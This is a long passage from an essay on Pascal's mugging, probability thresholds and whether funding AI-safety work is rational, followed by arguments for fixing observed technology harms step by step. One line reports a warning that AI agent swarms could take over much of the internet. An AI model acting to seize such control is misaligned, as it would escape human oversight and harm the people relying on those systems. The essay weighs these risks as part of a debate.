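Even so, each person may be right to ignore a risk that the group shouldn't ignore. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 operators, each with a 1-in-20,000 chance of success. If they all fire, the chance that at least one stops the asteroid is over 99%. But 1 in 20,000 is below Buffon's threshold, so no operator finds firing worth the small sacrifice, and the asteroid strikes the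 Earth.

They could avoid this by asking whether the group as a whole has a reasonable chance of success. But then what one operator ought to do would depend on how many strangers are sitting at similar consoles, even if none of them can affect the others.

### Paying for the chance to lose a million dollars

Thresholds also leave people open to a money pump, a series of choices that each look sensible to them but together are certain to leave them worse off. Kosonen constructs one with a threshold of 2%, to keep the numbers simple.

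In a hypothetical game, an event has a 2% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, the player gets $1. If it does, the player faces a coin toss to win $1 or lose $1,000,000. Just before the toss, somebody will offer to call it off, so the player wins and loses nothing. Any sane player would accept the offer.

| | No event (98%) | Event, lucky toss (1%) | Event, unlucky toss (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
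| Go through with the toss | $1 | $1 | −$1,000,000 |
| Call the toss off | $1 | $0 | $0 |

At the start of the game, though, the million-dollar loss has a probability of only 1%, which is below the threshold, so the player ignores it. Going through with the toss then looks worth 99 cents, and calling it off 98 cents. The player prefers to go through with it but foresees accepting the offer to call it off if it is made. So they pay half a cent now to prevent the offer, which keeps them exposed to the million-dollar loss. They could have had the same gamble for free by turning the offer down.

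A player with enough willpower might save the half-cent by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. But that plan means refusing the offer and accepting an even chance of losing a million dollars for an even chance of winning one. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view could recommend that, and notes that the loss can be made as large as one likes. She finds no plausible way for people who use thresholds to avoid this problem.

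Pascal can still be money-pumped if he ignores the mugger's offer on the grounds that he *knows* the mugger is lying. Kosonen argues this with an example of two lottery tickets. One pays a modest prize for five correct numbers, and the other pays a great prize for all seven. Suppose Pascal knows that the second ticket will lose but doesn't know this about the first. If he then learns that he has five numbers right, he no longer knows that he hasn't got all seven. He will then want to swap the first ticket for the second, even though today he would pay to prevent that swap.

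These results count against thresholds, but they give fanatics only limited support, because fanatics can be money-pumped too. A fanatic will swap any prize from a St Petersburg gamble for a fresh gamble, even if the swap costs $100. If the first gamble was slightly better than the fresh one, the fanatic will pay $50 in advance to rule out the swap, although refusing it when offered would have cost nothing.

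Cibinel (2023) raises another problem in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*. Some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore, so people who use thresholds need a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes they may ignore. Cibinel argues that any precise procedure, including tail discounting, either brings back fanatical choices or produces circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the situation doesn't help.

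### Keeping only stochastic dominance

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) drops expected value as the general rule but keeps stochastic dominance, the principle behind the argument about ancient Egypt. This rule forbids choosing an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some, and it permits any other choice.

Taken alone, this rule permits far too much. It lets someone choose a certain $1 over a 99% chance of a million dollars, because the certain dollar is more likely to yield at least $1. Tarsney's main point is that the rule becomes much stricter once we add background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about everything the choice doesn't affect. In his example, a young woman choosing a fund for her retirement savings cares about her total wealth at 65, which depends on both the fund and her other assets, whose future value she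 doesn't know. For someone who cares about the total value of the world, the background is everything else that ever happens.

Tarsney proves that any option with a higher expected value becomes dominant if there is enough background uncertainty, but more is needed when the advantage comes from a tiny chance of an extreme payoff. For a rough calculation, suppose one option saves one life for certain and the other is a gamble that saves an enormous number with probability p. Suppose also that beliefs about the background follow a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and tails that shrink at a steady rate. The gamble is then compulsory only if the spread of the background is at least about 1/p lives, however large the prize. That is about 20 lives for a 1-in-20 chance and 10 quadrillion lives for the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion.

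This rule gives much of what they want to people who object both to having to pay the mugger and to setting a probability threshold. It requires them to take good everyday bets but gradually makes bets optional as the odds get longer. Pascal can rationally keep his wallet or hand it over.

Stochastic dominance lets Pascal refuse the mugger only if he isn't too unsure about the rest of the universe. Kosonen notes that with the right kind of background uncertainty, the rule demands fanatical choices, as Wilkinson's Egyptian argument showed. Anyone who takes seriously the possibility of a vast number of inhabited planets might well have background uncertainty with a spread of more than 10 quadrillion lives. A person who judges acts only by the difference they make has no background to be uncertain about, so the rule again permits almost anything.

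### Letting doubt grow with the promise

The remaining remedies keep expected value but revise the probability. They can help only against muggers, who may be lying. The devil's trades have fixed odds, so there is no probability to revise.

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, begins with a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Nobody would want to go first. Baumann observes that Bostrom's Pascal makes this mistake when he names a probability before hearing the reward. He should have kept waiting to hear the reward first, as he did when the offers were in livres.

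The post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* raises a natural objection. If the mugger has magic powers, they could presumably deliver any amount of happiness. Pascal's confidence should then depend on how likely the powers are to exist, and at some point it should stop falling as the promised reward grows.

Hiller and Hasan show what happens if Pascal tries anyway. Their Pascal says that the chance of receiving x days of bliss is:

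1 ÷ (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

Pascal's formula gives a promise of a single day about a one-in-a-billion chance, and no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss, who claims that whenever he promises x days, another 2ˣ muggers are silently promising the same. The expected value is now infinite. Pascal can avoid this by putting 2ˣ into his formula, but the mugger asks what reason he has for doing so, other than wanting to keep his wallet, and Pascal can't think of one.

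The economist Robin Hanson had supplied a possible reason in a comment under Yudkowsky's original post. He suggested that situations in which huge numbers of people get hurt should have little correlation with what any random person claims to be able to cause. If one person controls the fate of N others, then before any evidence comes in, the chance that a given member of the group is the one in control should be about 1/N.

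This penalty exactly cancels the mugger's advantage. If he threatens N people, the prior is 1/N, so the expected loss is N × 1/N, or one life, whether he says a thousand or 3↑↑↑↑3. Unlike Pascal's improvised formula, the penalty also has a justification independent of the wish to refuse the mugger.

Yudkowsky argued in a 2013 reply, *Pascal's Muggle*, that with a prior that small, no evidence could ever change the listener's mind. Even if the mugger tore open the sky, a listener who applied the penalty strictly would still have to call him a liar. An observation multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times likelier the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. If there is even one chance in a trillion of hallucinating a hole in the sky, seeing one can multiply the odds by at most a trillion, which is far too little to make a claim with a prior of 1/3↑↑↑↑3 believable. Yet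 a person who had travelled with the mugger to another dimension and watched him save people there would surely start to believe him.

The penalty is much less prohibitive for smaller numbers. A claim to affect 10¹⁶ people starts with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁶, which evidence can overcome. Until it does, the expected number of lives roughly equals the strength of the evidence. If the evidence favours the claim by a million to one, the expected number is about a million, whether the future holds 10¹⁶ people or 10⁵². People who applied the penalty would therefore argue about the evidence much more than about the size of the future.

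*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* separates out one part of the penalty, the principle that nobody should be rewarded just for saying a larger number. Saving 20,000 birds can matter much more than saving 2,000 if the figure comes from mathematics that others can check, but it shouldn't if somebody picked the figure while designing a pamphlet. This seems to be the most useful part of Hanson's idea, and it still holds against Yudkowsky's objection, because a number in a pamphlet is hardly evidence in the way a hole in the sky is.

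### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan answer the mugger with the rival-god objection to Pascal's original wager. In their version, as Pascal is about to pay, a stranger points out that someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely *because* he refused. That is absurdly unlikely, but so is the mugger's offer, and Pascal has no reason to think either is more likely. The mugger tricked him by mentioning only the possibility that favored paying.

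The slightest imbalance would still decide the choice, as it did in Yudkowsky's version, but Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal can't see any imbalance with the evidence he has. The mugger objects that he has at least given his word. They reply that someone with unlimited powers would hardly bother with a wallet, so begging for one is evidence against his claim to have them.

This answer creates a problem for them, because if the begging counts against the mugger, the two possibilities no longer balance. The imbalance happens to favour keeping the wallet, as Pascal wants, but he now has a reason to look for other tiny imbalances, and he can't know in advance that they will all favour keeping it.

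Still, the approach handles the division problem better than a threshold does, because it discards possibilities when they are symmetrical, not when they are small. If Pascal steps away from the mugger, he lowers the chance of a blow at every quadrillionth of a second, so none of those chances cancels out and he is right to move. Hiller and Hasan treat a car journey the same way. The emissions have a slight chance of making the world worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the harm should be counted however small it is.

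### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more general correction on its blog in August 2011. He worried about donors who take rough estimates of a charity's value literally. Donors already have some idea of how much good charities usually do before they see an estimate. He argued that they should treat the estimate as a noisy measurement and average it with that prior expectation, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

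If the prior and the measurement error both follow a bell curve, the averaging has an exact formula. Let the prior have mean m and spread s (its standard deviation), and let the estimate be x with error e. Then:

Adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

With a prior of mean 0 and spread 1, this reduces to x ÷ (1 + e²).

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |
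| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 0.000001 |

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 loses half its value, while an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 loses almost all of it, because it carries so little information. If the error grows in proportion to the claim, a mugger who raises his offer makes it less attractive.

Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate for AI safety was 100 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bednets. If we take one life per $100 as the unit, keep the same prior, and suppose that the AI estimate could be wrong by as much as its own size, it falls to 0.01. That is below the bednet figure, which barely changes because it is based on good measurements. Their main AI estimate, a trillion lives per $100, falls to a trillionth of a life. So on these assumptions, a donor who learns that the future could be bigger should value AI safety less, which can't be right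 as a general rule.

The main reply to Karnofsky is that his conclusion comes mostly from assuming a bell curve. A bell curve with a spread of 1 makes a true value of 1,000 less likely than 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so a donor who uses it is virtually certain in advance that no such charity exists. That seems far too confident, since a few projects, such as the eradication of smallpox, have done vastly more good than most. It also resembles the dogmatism that Yudkowsky found in Hanson's penalty.

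Suppose the donor allows instead that one project in a million really is worth 1,000, and that the rest follow the bell curve. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of only 100 would shrink to about 0.1 under the bell curve alone. With the one-in-a-million exception, it stays at about 1,000, because a measurement made honestly would almost never be off by ten times its usual error. But if the error is 1,000, the exception raises the adjusted value only from 0.001 to about 0.003. The reply therefore works for large claims with decent evidence, while Karnofsky's advice still applies to those that are little more than guesses.

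### Two risks from AI

Suppose that a $1 billion programme would eliminate the risk of human extinction from AI, that the same money spent on bednets would save 250,000 lives, and that 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake. The programme then has a far higher expected value than the bednets, whether the risk is one in 20 or one in a million, a level that is routine in aviation safety. The proposed changes to the decision rule give more varied results.

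| Remedy | Risk of 1 in a million | Risk of 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of ten billion lives | Bednets: the programme is worth at most 10,000 lives | Programme: worth up to 500 million lives |
| Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold | Bednets | Programme |
| Monton's threshold | Programme | Programme |
| Stochastic dominance | Programme compulsory if the background spread is above about 250 billion lives, otherwise optional | Compulsory above about 5 million lives |
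| Hanson's penalty | Programme, if evidence of about 10 billion to one supports the figure | Programme, if evidence of about 500 trillion to one supports it |
| Many muggers | Programme, unless it is as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it | The same |
| Karnofsky's adjustment | Depends on how well anyone has measured the risk | The same |

The ceiling and the two older thresholds lead to different conclusions about the two risks. They address the objection that the probability is too small. Karnofsky's adjustment addresses the objection that nothing supports the probability, and it can discount a guess of one in 20 more heavily than a well-measured probability of one in a million.

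Some of the evidence that Hanson's penalty requires is easy to get, even though the penalty looks the most demanding. If 10¹⁶ people will live after us, fewer than one person in a million is alive today, and the date is enough to tell us that we are among them. For a 1-in-20 risk, the remaining factor of hundreds of millions has to come from evidence that this particular programme would decide the outcome.

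The table also assumes that one decision-maker controls the whole billion dollars. A donor who gives $10,000 pays for a hundred-thousandth of the programme, so even with a 1-in-20 risk, the donation makes a difference of only 1 in 2 million. That counts for nothing under Buffon's threshold, and each of the 100,000 donors needed would have the same reason to keep the money. The asteroid operators are in the same position. Kosonen, who argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism, examines the idea that donors should consider what they can achieve together. Donors who do this can fund the programme, but each must then count a contribution that falls below the threshold on its own.

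## The case that AI risk is not a mugging

Most people who work on AI safety would not pay Pascal's mugger, and they deny that they are asking anyone else to. Bram Cohen, who created the BitTorrent file-sharing system, thinks some of them are asking for exactly that. In his version, a stranded alien needs $20 to repair a spaceship and promises to return with a "bazillion" dollars' worth of resources. The expected value favours paying. But if everyone on a planet reasoned this way, con artists claiming to be aliens would soon have all the money, so Cohen would keep his $20 until he met an alien with some evidence. He likens the alien to institutes that study AI safety without building any AI, which he says ask for resources to prevent armageddon and "have accomplished diddly".

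A reader objected that surveys put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, which is too high for a Pascal's mugging. Cohen answered that he wasn't disputing the chance of a catastrophe, which he called "small but not tiny". The tiny number in his calculation was the chance that a particular group of researchers would prevent it. Many replies to the charge of mugging miss this because they defend only the estimated chance of a catastrophe.

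### Large stakes and small chances

Yudkowsky first replied that high stakes don't make an outcome improbable. This is correct, but it doesn't show that AI safety work has a good chance of succeeding. He later went further, writing that, on existential risk, "I abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning".

He had two reasons. If a project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be another with a better chance, and the money should go there. Also, if people claim that their argument works however small the probability is, nothing they could learn about the world would change their conclusion. Karnofsky, whose adjustment shrinks poorly supported estimates, largely agreed. He said the adjustment doesn't rule out charities working on existential risk, only those that give no strong reason to think they can make an impact.

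Yudkowsky's first reason assumes that a project with a decent chance exists. The reader who argued with Cohen admitted that hardly anyone thinks the AI safety organisations have a highly effective plan, and said MIRI itself would not have much hope even with a billion dollars. But he thought an agreement to stop building more powerful AI had at least a 5% chance of working. If he is right, Cohen's complaint counts against certain institutes but not against the wider cause.

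Other defenders argue from weaker premises. Chappell's *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026) assumes only a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. Chappell concludes that this chance justifies urgent investigation and precautions, but leaves open what form they should take.

Thorstad distrusts arguments that begin by granting a claim some modest probability. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he invents the "time of carols hypothesis", on which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Nobody would give that a 1% probability. Countless incompatible stories about the distant future are possible, so most of them must have very low probabilities, and anyone who wants to assign 1% to a particular story has to argue for it. His main targets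 are claims about the next million years, but he also doubts that AI poses a large risk in the near term. Where estimates of that risk come from is a separate question, since even a well-supported 1% would not change Cohen's tiny number.

### Pilots, voters and researchers

Lewis's examples from aviation come closer to answering Cohen, because they concern what one person's effort adds. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours. Airliners can fly on the remaining engine, and the most recent fatal crashes from engine failure that Lewis could find were in the 1990s. The chance of such a crash on a given flight is well below one in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and, before each take-off, plan what they would do if an engine stopped. Skipping the plan once would almost certainly make no difference, but nobody thinks a pilot who plans anyway has fallen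 for a mugging.

Lewis also shows that the probability of a harm depends heavily on what we count as a single action. On his rough figures, crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million chance of injury. Someone who did it every day for eighty years would have about a one-in-five chance of injury. He suggests that a risk is too ordinary to count as a mugging if its probability reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the actions involved.

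Pilots differ from AI safety researchers in two ways. First, airlines have records of millions of flights, so they know roughly how much each precaution helps. A commenter under Lewis's post proposed that any probability, however small, is acceptable if good evidence supports it, and that Pascalian probabilities are the ones people more or less make up. Lewis preferred to lower a doubtful estimate, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and then treat the result like any other number. Second, a pilot's plan takes a few minutes, whereas AI safety can take up a whole career, so the researcher needs a much better chance of making a difference.

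Robert Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, tried to estimate that chance. He imagined someone who believes that there is a 10% chance of people creating a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) within a century, and a 30% chance that they can make it safe if they work harder and start earlier. Five suitable researchers, working on the problem for the rest of their careers, raise the chance of solving it by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. So:

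10% × 0.3% = 0.03% for the team, or 0.006% for each member

That is about 1 in 17,000. Wiblin compared it to working on a malaria cure, helping to contain an Ebola outbreak or voting. A common rule of thumb, which Lewis also mentions, puts the chance that a single vote decides an election with ten million voters between one in a million and one in ten million. Wiblin's researcher has a far better chance than the voter, and the calculation doesn't depend on the number of future lives.

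Wiblin didn't mind people calling his numbers over-optimistic, as long as they argued about the numbers. One of them is certainly out of date. He checked his estimate by noting that five researchers would add 20% to the existing effort, which implies a field of about 25 people. A newcomer to today's larger field adds a smaller share. His comparisons are also imperfect. As a commenter on a later post noted, cancer researchers make several useful breakthroughs every year and can tell when they have made one, which is much harder in AI safety. A voter also helps to keep democracy going even when their vote doesn't decide the outcome.

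### God's coin

Thornley argued in April 2026 that both sides had misunderstood the charge. His story, like Yudkowsky's, has a stranger in a dark alley. At the end of time, God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. The stranger says he will make it land heads in return for his victim's wallet. The chance that he is telling the truth is one in a "bajillion", but the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When the victim complains of a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be one, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

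This is no reason to pay. The coin would have landed heads half the time anyway, so handing over the wallet saves five people from hell in expectation, but only through a one-in-two-bajillion chance of making any difference. An AI safety advocate who answers the charge of mugging with "but the risk is 10%" is making the same argument as the stranger. A reader of Thing of Things who works in AI safety had made the point more gently, saying that the risk may be substantial while a typical person's influence on it is vanishingly small.

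The baseline still matters. Nobody can lower a risk of one in a million by more than one in a million, and a project that removes a fixed fraction of a risk achieves more when the risk is larger. Wiblin's researcher would have made a tenth as much difference if the chance of superintelligence had been 1%.

Thornley thinks that one person's chance of making a difference is high enough. He says that most of his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, and can influence someone who influences someone who influences them. This is the weakest part of his argument, because if almost everybody is within a few steps of a president, this closeness gives nobody much of an advantage, and most messages get lost on the way. He is surely right that the chance is higher than one in a bajillion, but it could still be extremely small.

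A commenter raised a more serious problem. Thornley's stranger either helps or does nothing, whereas an attempt to reduce AI risk may increase it. The commenter added that most people in the field think some respected projects are increasing it, but disagree about which ones. Thornley accepted that the chance of causing a catastrophe has to count as well, a worry pilots don't have when they plan for engine failure. Suppose someone's work has a one-in-10-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a one-in-12-million chance of causing one. The work then reduces the risk by only one in 60 million, and if the second chance were slightly higher than estimated, the work would increase the risk. Larger stakes don't help, because they multiply both chances equally.

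### Eight million expected lives

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, makes the case without relying on future generations. He wrote that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, it is surely worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. Gowers agreed to join the advisory panel of an institute that his colleague Jacob Tsimerman was founding for mathematicians to work on AI safety, although he was less worried than Tsimerman and unsure how worried he ought to be.

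With about 8.3 billion people alive, the sum is:

8.3 billion × 0.001 = 8.3 million lives

This calculation works only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, for example a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it meant a thousandth of the risk, a 10% risk would fall to 9.99% and the expected number would be 830,000. The argument also assumes that mathematicians can achieve the reduction, and Gowers offers no evidence that they can. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

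Suppose the reduction takes 10,000 people their whole careers. Each person's equal share is a reduction of one in ten million, or 830 expected lives saved. Saving that many lives by donating to bednets, at $4,000 a life, would cost $3.3 million, or $83,000 a year for forty years. Few people can give that much, so most of the 10,000 would do more good in AI safety, even if they cared only about people alive today.

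But an equal share is an average, and someone deciding whether to join needs to know how much one more person would add. The table compares the equal share with two less favourable cases. In the first, 5,000 people achieve 90% of the reduction before the newcomer, who is among the rest, adds anything. The second is the earlier example, in which the work might also cause a catastrophe.

| Case | One person's difference | Expected lives saved | Yearly bednet donation that saves as many |
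|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 in 10 million | 830 | $83,000 |
| Latecomer | 1 in 50 million | 166 | $17,000 |
| Work that might backfire | 1 in 60 million | about 140 | $14,000 |

A well-paid engineer could give $17,000 a year, so in the last two cases the better choice depends on who is choosing. All three probabilities are below Lewis's one in a million, and some thresholds would exclude them, but they are far above the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion.

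Another commenter on Thornley's post argued that having only a small chance of making a difference shouldn't worry anyone if the chances add up across people, as they do for the asteroid operators. If handing over a bajillion wallets would make God's coin certain to land heads, it would be foolish for everyone to refuse. This seems right, but it depends on why each person's chance is small. If the stranger is lying, handing over a bajillion wallets achieves no more than handing over one.

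Yudkowsky draws the line in the same place. Each extra dollar adds only slightly to the probability that a large all-or-nothing project succeeds, and he doesn't count that as Pascalian. He does if the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability and people cite the size of the payoff to end the discussion. By that standard, the case for the 10,000 mathematicians isn't Pascalian if Gowers's tenth of a percentage point is realistic, but it is if their whole approach has only one chance in a quadrillion of working, even if another 10,000 are recruited.

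### Governments, laboratories and donors

Some of the disagreement disappears once we ask who is deciding. A commenter told Thornley that people who cite a high baseline risk are usually discussing what society or the United States should do, and take for granted that a determined government could lower the risk considerably. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated when a government is deciding, but said it is far too doubtful when an individual is. Thorstad also allows that projects to protect the long-term future may clear a very low probability threshold, particularly when we judge them collectively rather than donation by donation, but he adds that every further doubtful assumption lowers the probability.

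Governments already have ordinary methods for valuing small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 a year to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) extend this method to disasters that kill many people at once and find that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of a year's consumption.

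Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for AI is that $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves 3,400 lives in expectation among the 340 million people in the United States. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $34 billion, so by the same method the American government should spend the money even if it counts only people now living in the country.

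A laboratory that builds advanced AI is in a different position, because it may cause the catastrophe itself. Suppose the total risk is 10% and five laboratories contribute equally to it. If one stops and nobody takes over its work, the risk falls by two percentage points, twenty times Gowers's figure. If the other four take over the work, stopping achieves almost nothing. The laboratory therefore has to estimate how its rivals would respond, which is difficult. But its chance of making a difference isn't tiny in the way a passer-by's is. The comparison with the alley is also strained, because the laboratory is being asked to avoid creating a danger, not to pay a stranger who promises to remove one.

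The case is hardest to make for a single donor. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, $10,000 lowers the risk by one in ten billion, which saves an expected 0.83 lives among people now living. The same money spent on bednets saves 2.5. The government and the donor use the same estimate of what the money does, but the government will pay $10 million to save a life, while the donor can save one for $4,000.

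The donor's answer changes if the chance of catastrophe is 10% instead of Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%. If the $10,000 still removes the same fraction of the risk, it saves 83 living people in expectation, about thirty times as many as bednets would. A donor who accepts only the 0.1% can still favour AI safety by counting future generations, but must then let a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe outweigh the two or three lives that bednets would save.

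## The case for repairing observed harms step by step

Nobody will find out whether a $10,000 donation lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in ten billion. If no catastrophe comes, there probably wouldn't have been one without the donation either, and if one does come, there may be nobody left to check the estimate. People who want to repair observed harms first see this as a worse problem than how small the probability is. When a machine injures someone, investigators can look for the cause, change the machine and count the injuries that follow. If they get the cause wrong, the injuries continue and they have to look again.

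### Reform by small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper defended step-by-step repair in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian reformers, who rebuild everything to fit a plan for the ideal society, with piecemeal reformers, who look for the worst evils around them and attack those one at a time. He preferred piecemeal reform partly because people who can't agree on an ideal society can often agree that hunger is bad. Piecemeal reform also does less damage when it goes wrong. A badly designed unemployment insurance scheme hurts some people, but the government can amend it. If a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result, so the government learns very little from its mistakes.

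Popper added in a 1947 lecture that the misery of one generation must not be used merely as a means to the happiness of later ones. He was thinking of revolutionaries, but his principle is hard to reconcile with the view that 10⁵² future lives outweigh everyone now alive.

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom imagined an official who has to make policy on inflation. An official following the textbook method would list every value at stake, from full employment to the safety of small savings, decide how much of each to trade for the others, and score every possible policy. Nobody has the time or the information for this. Real officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one of them and expect to come back to the problem. They know roughly what a small change will do because they have seen similar changes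 before, and they can correct a mistake before it grows. Lindblom admitted that officials who work like this may overlook an excellent policy because no small step leads to it.

Bostrom's Pascal uses something close to the textbook method, assigning a value to every outcome and a probability to every claim, and as a result he hands over his wallet. Under Lindblom's approach, he might have lent the mugger one livre and waited to see whether ten came back, or asked for one extra happy day from the Seventh Dimension as a sample. The most obvious objection to this approach is that a catastrophe that can happen only once allows no such trial, but many of the dangers from computers do allow one.

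### Too dumb, not too smart

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, the AI researcher Alan Bundy (2017) argued that the danger comes from machines that are "too dumb". He thought intelligence has many dimensions, and he rejected the idea of a single scale on which computers will soon overtake humans. In his view, AI systems tend to be extremely good at one narrow task and useless at everything else. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but couldn't move the pieces on a physical board.

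People see a machine win at Go and assume it must be clever in other ways. They then trust a diagnostic program with a disease it doesn't cover, or a self-driving car in a situation its designers never anticipated, and somebody gets hurt. Bundy wanted AI systems to contain a model of their own limits so they could warn users who were about to exceed them. He also wanted systems that can explain their reasoning, better methods for verifying software that keeps changing, and a duty on designers to tell users about a system's limits.

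A letter to Communications of the ACM, which had published the piece, objected that Bundy's four example systems gave too limited a picture of AI. This objection looks stronger now that one language model can write software, translate and discuss a diagnosis. Bundy expected many separate machines, each suited to its own task. His point about misplaced trust still holds, though, because when a system does many things well, people have more reason to assume it will do the next thing well too.

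Bundy allowed that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people let it control weapons of mass destruction. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1983 American plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. The system would have had only seconds to react, so no human could have approved its decisions. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the war the system was meant to prevent. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack, and people had caught the errors in time. Bundy was therefore using small, observed errors as evidence for the risk of a catastrophe that had never happened.

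### Normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned a similar outlook into a general policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. In their view, both the benefits and the risks come mainly from using AI rather than inventing it, and its use spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous.

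One example is a program from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Another example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too fast.

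For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains this as reacting nimbly to unforeseen effects, without relying on prediction or trying to prevent every harm. It adds that resilience also matters for harms spread thinly across society. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

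They say they are describing the median outcome, and they don't put probabilities on the alternatives. This leaves a gap in the argument, because someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe can agree with their account of the median and still worry about the 10%.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (September 2026) argues that existential framing "distorts the arithmetic" of ordinary policy. Once human extinction enters the calculation, almost any sacrifice to prevent it becomes tolerable, even though an outcome's severity is little evidence of its probability. This differs from the claim that such talk distracts people from present harms, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call the Distraction Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Yudkowsky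 said much the same about severity and probability when he defended cryonics, so the two sides agree on more than they seem to.

The article presents the atomic scientists of 1942 as a model. They wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, so Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others worked through the physics and found that it could not. The article calls for the same discipline from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who had just warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

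This is a reasonable request, but the example fits poorly with a policy of repairing harms after they happen, because nobody could have revised the rules after the atmosphere had ignited. Bethe also had equations for the reaction he was worried about, and no comparable equations exist for a swarm of AI agents.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, suggests a way to bring such fears closer to problems that people know how to work on. He uses a standard breakdown of risk:

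Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is the value of what could be lost, hazard is the probability of the dangerous event, and vulnerability is how badly that event would damage what is exposed to it. A mugger increases only the exposure, by adding more people to the threat. Engineers and doctors mostly work on hazard and vulnerability. If the fear is that AI will help somebody build a "supervirus", the immediate hazard is the virus, which someone might build a little later without AI. Stronger public health institutions would help whether or not AI was involved. Benthall recognises that the fear of AI dominating humanity for its own ends is different, but he thinks researchers should study specific vulnerabilities there too, such as the supply of energy and parts that the machines would need.

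### The repair cycle

The step-by-step approach is a cycle with five stages. In detection, someone notices a harm and tells someone who can act on it. Investigation finds the cause, and repair removes it from the machines already in use. A rule then requires other manufacturers to take the same precaution, or makes the next failure easier to notice. Finally, a check shows whether the harm has stopped. If it hasn't, the investigation starts again.

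The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine went through this cycle more than once. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed eleven machines in American and Canadian hospitals. Each could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment used a beam roughly a hundred times stronger, fired at a metal target that a turntable first had to move into place. An earlier model had separate hardware to block the strong beam if the turntable was in the wrong position, but on the Therac-25, AECL left this to the software.

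Detection failed first. In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, said that the machine had burned her. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether this was possible, and the company said it was not. When a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose the following month, AECL did investigate. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, so they guessed that a switch on the turntable was to blame. They changed the design and claimed this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but four more patients then received overdoses.

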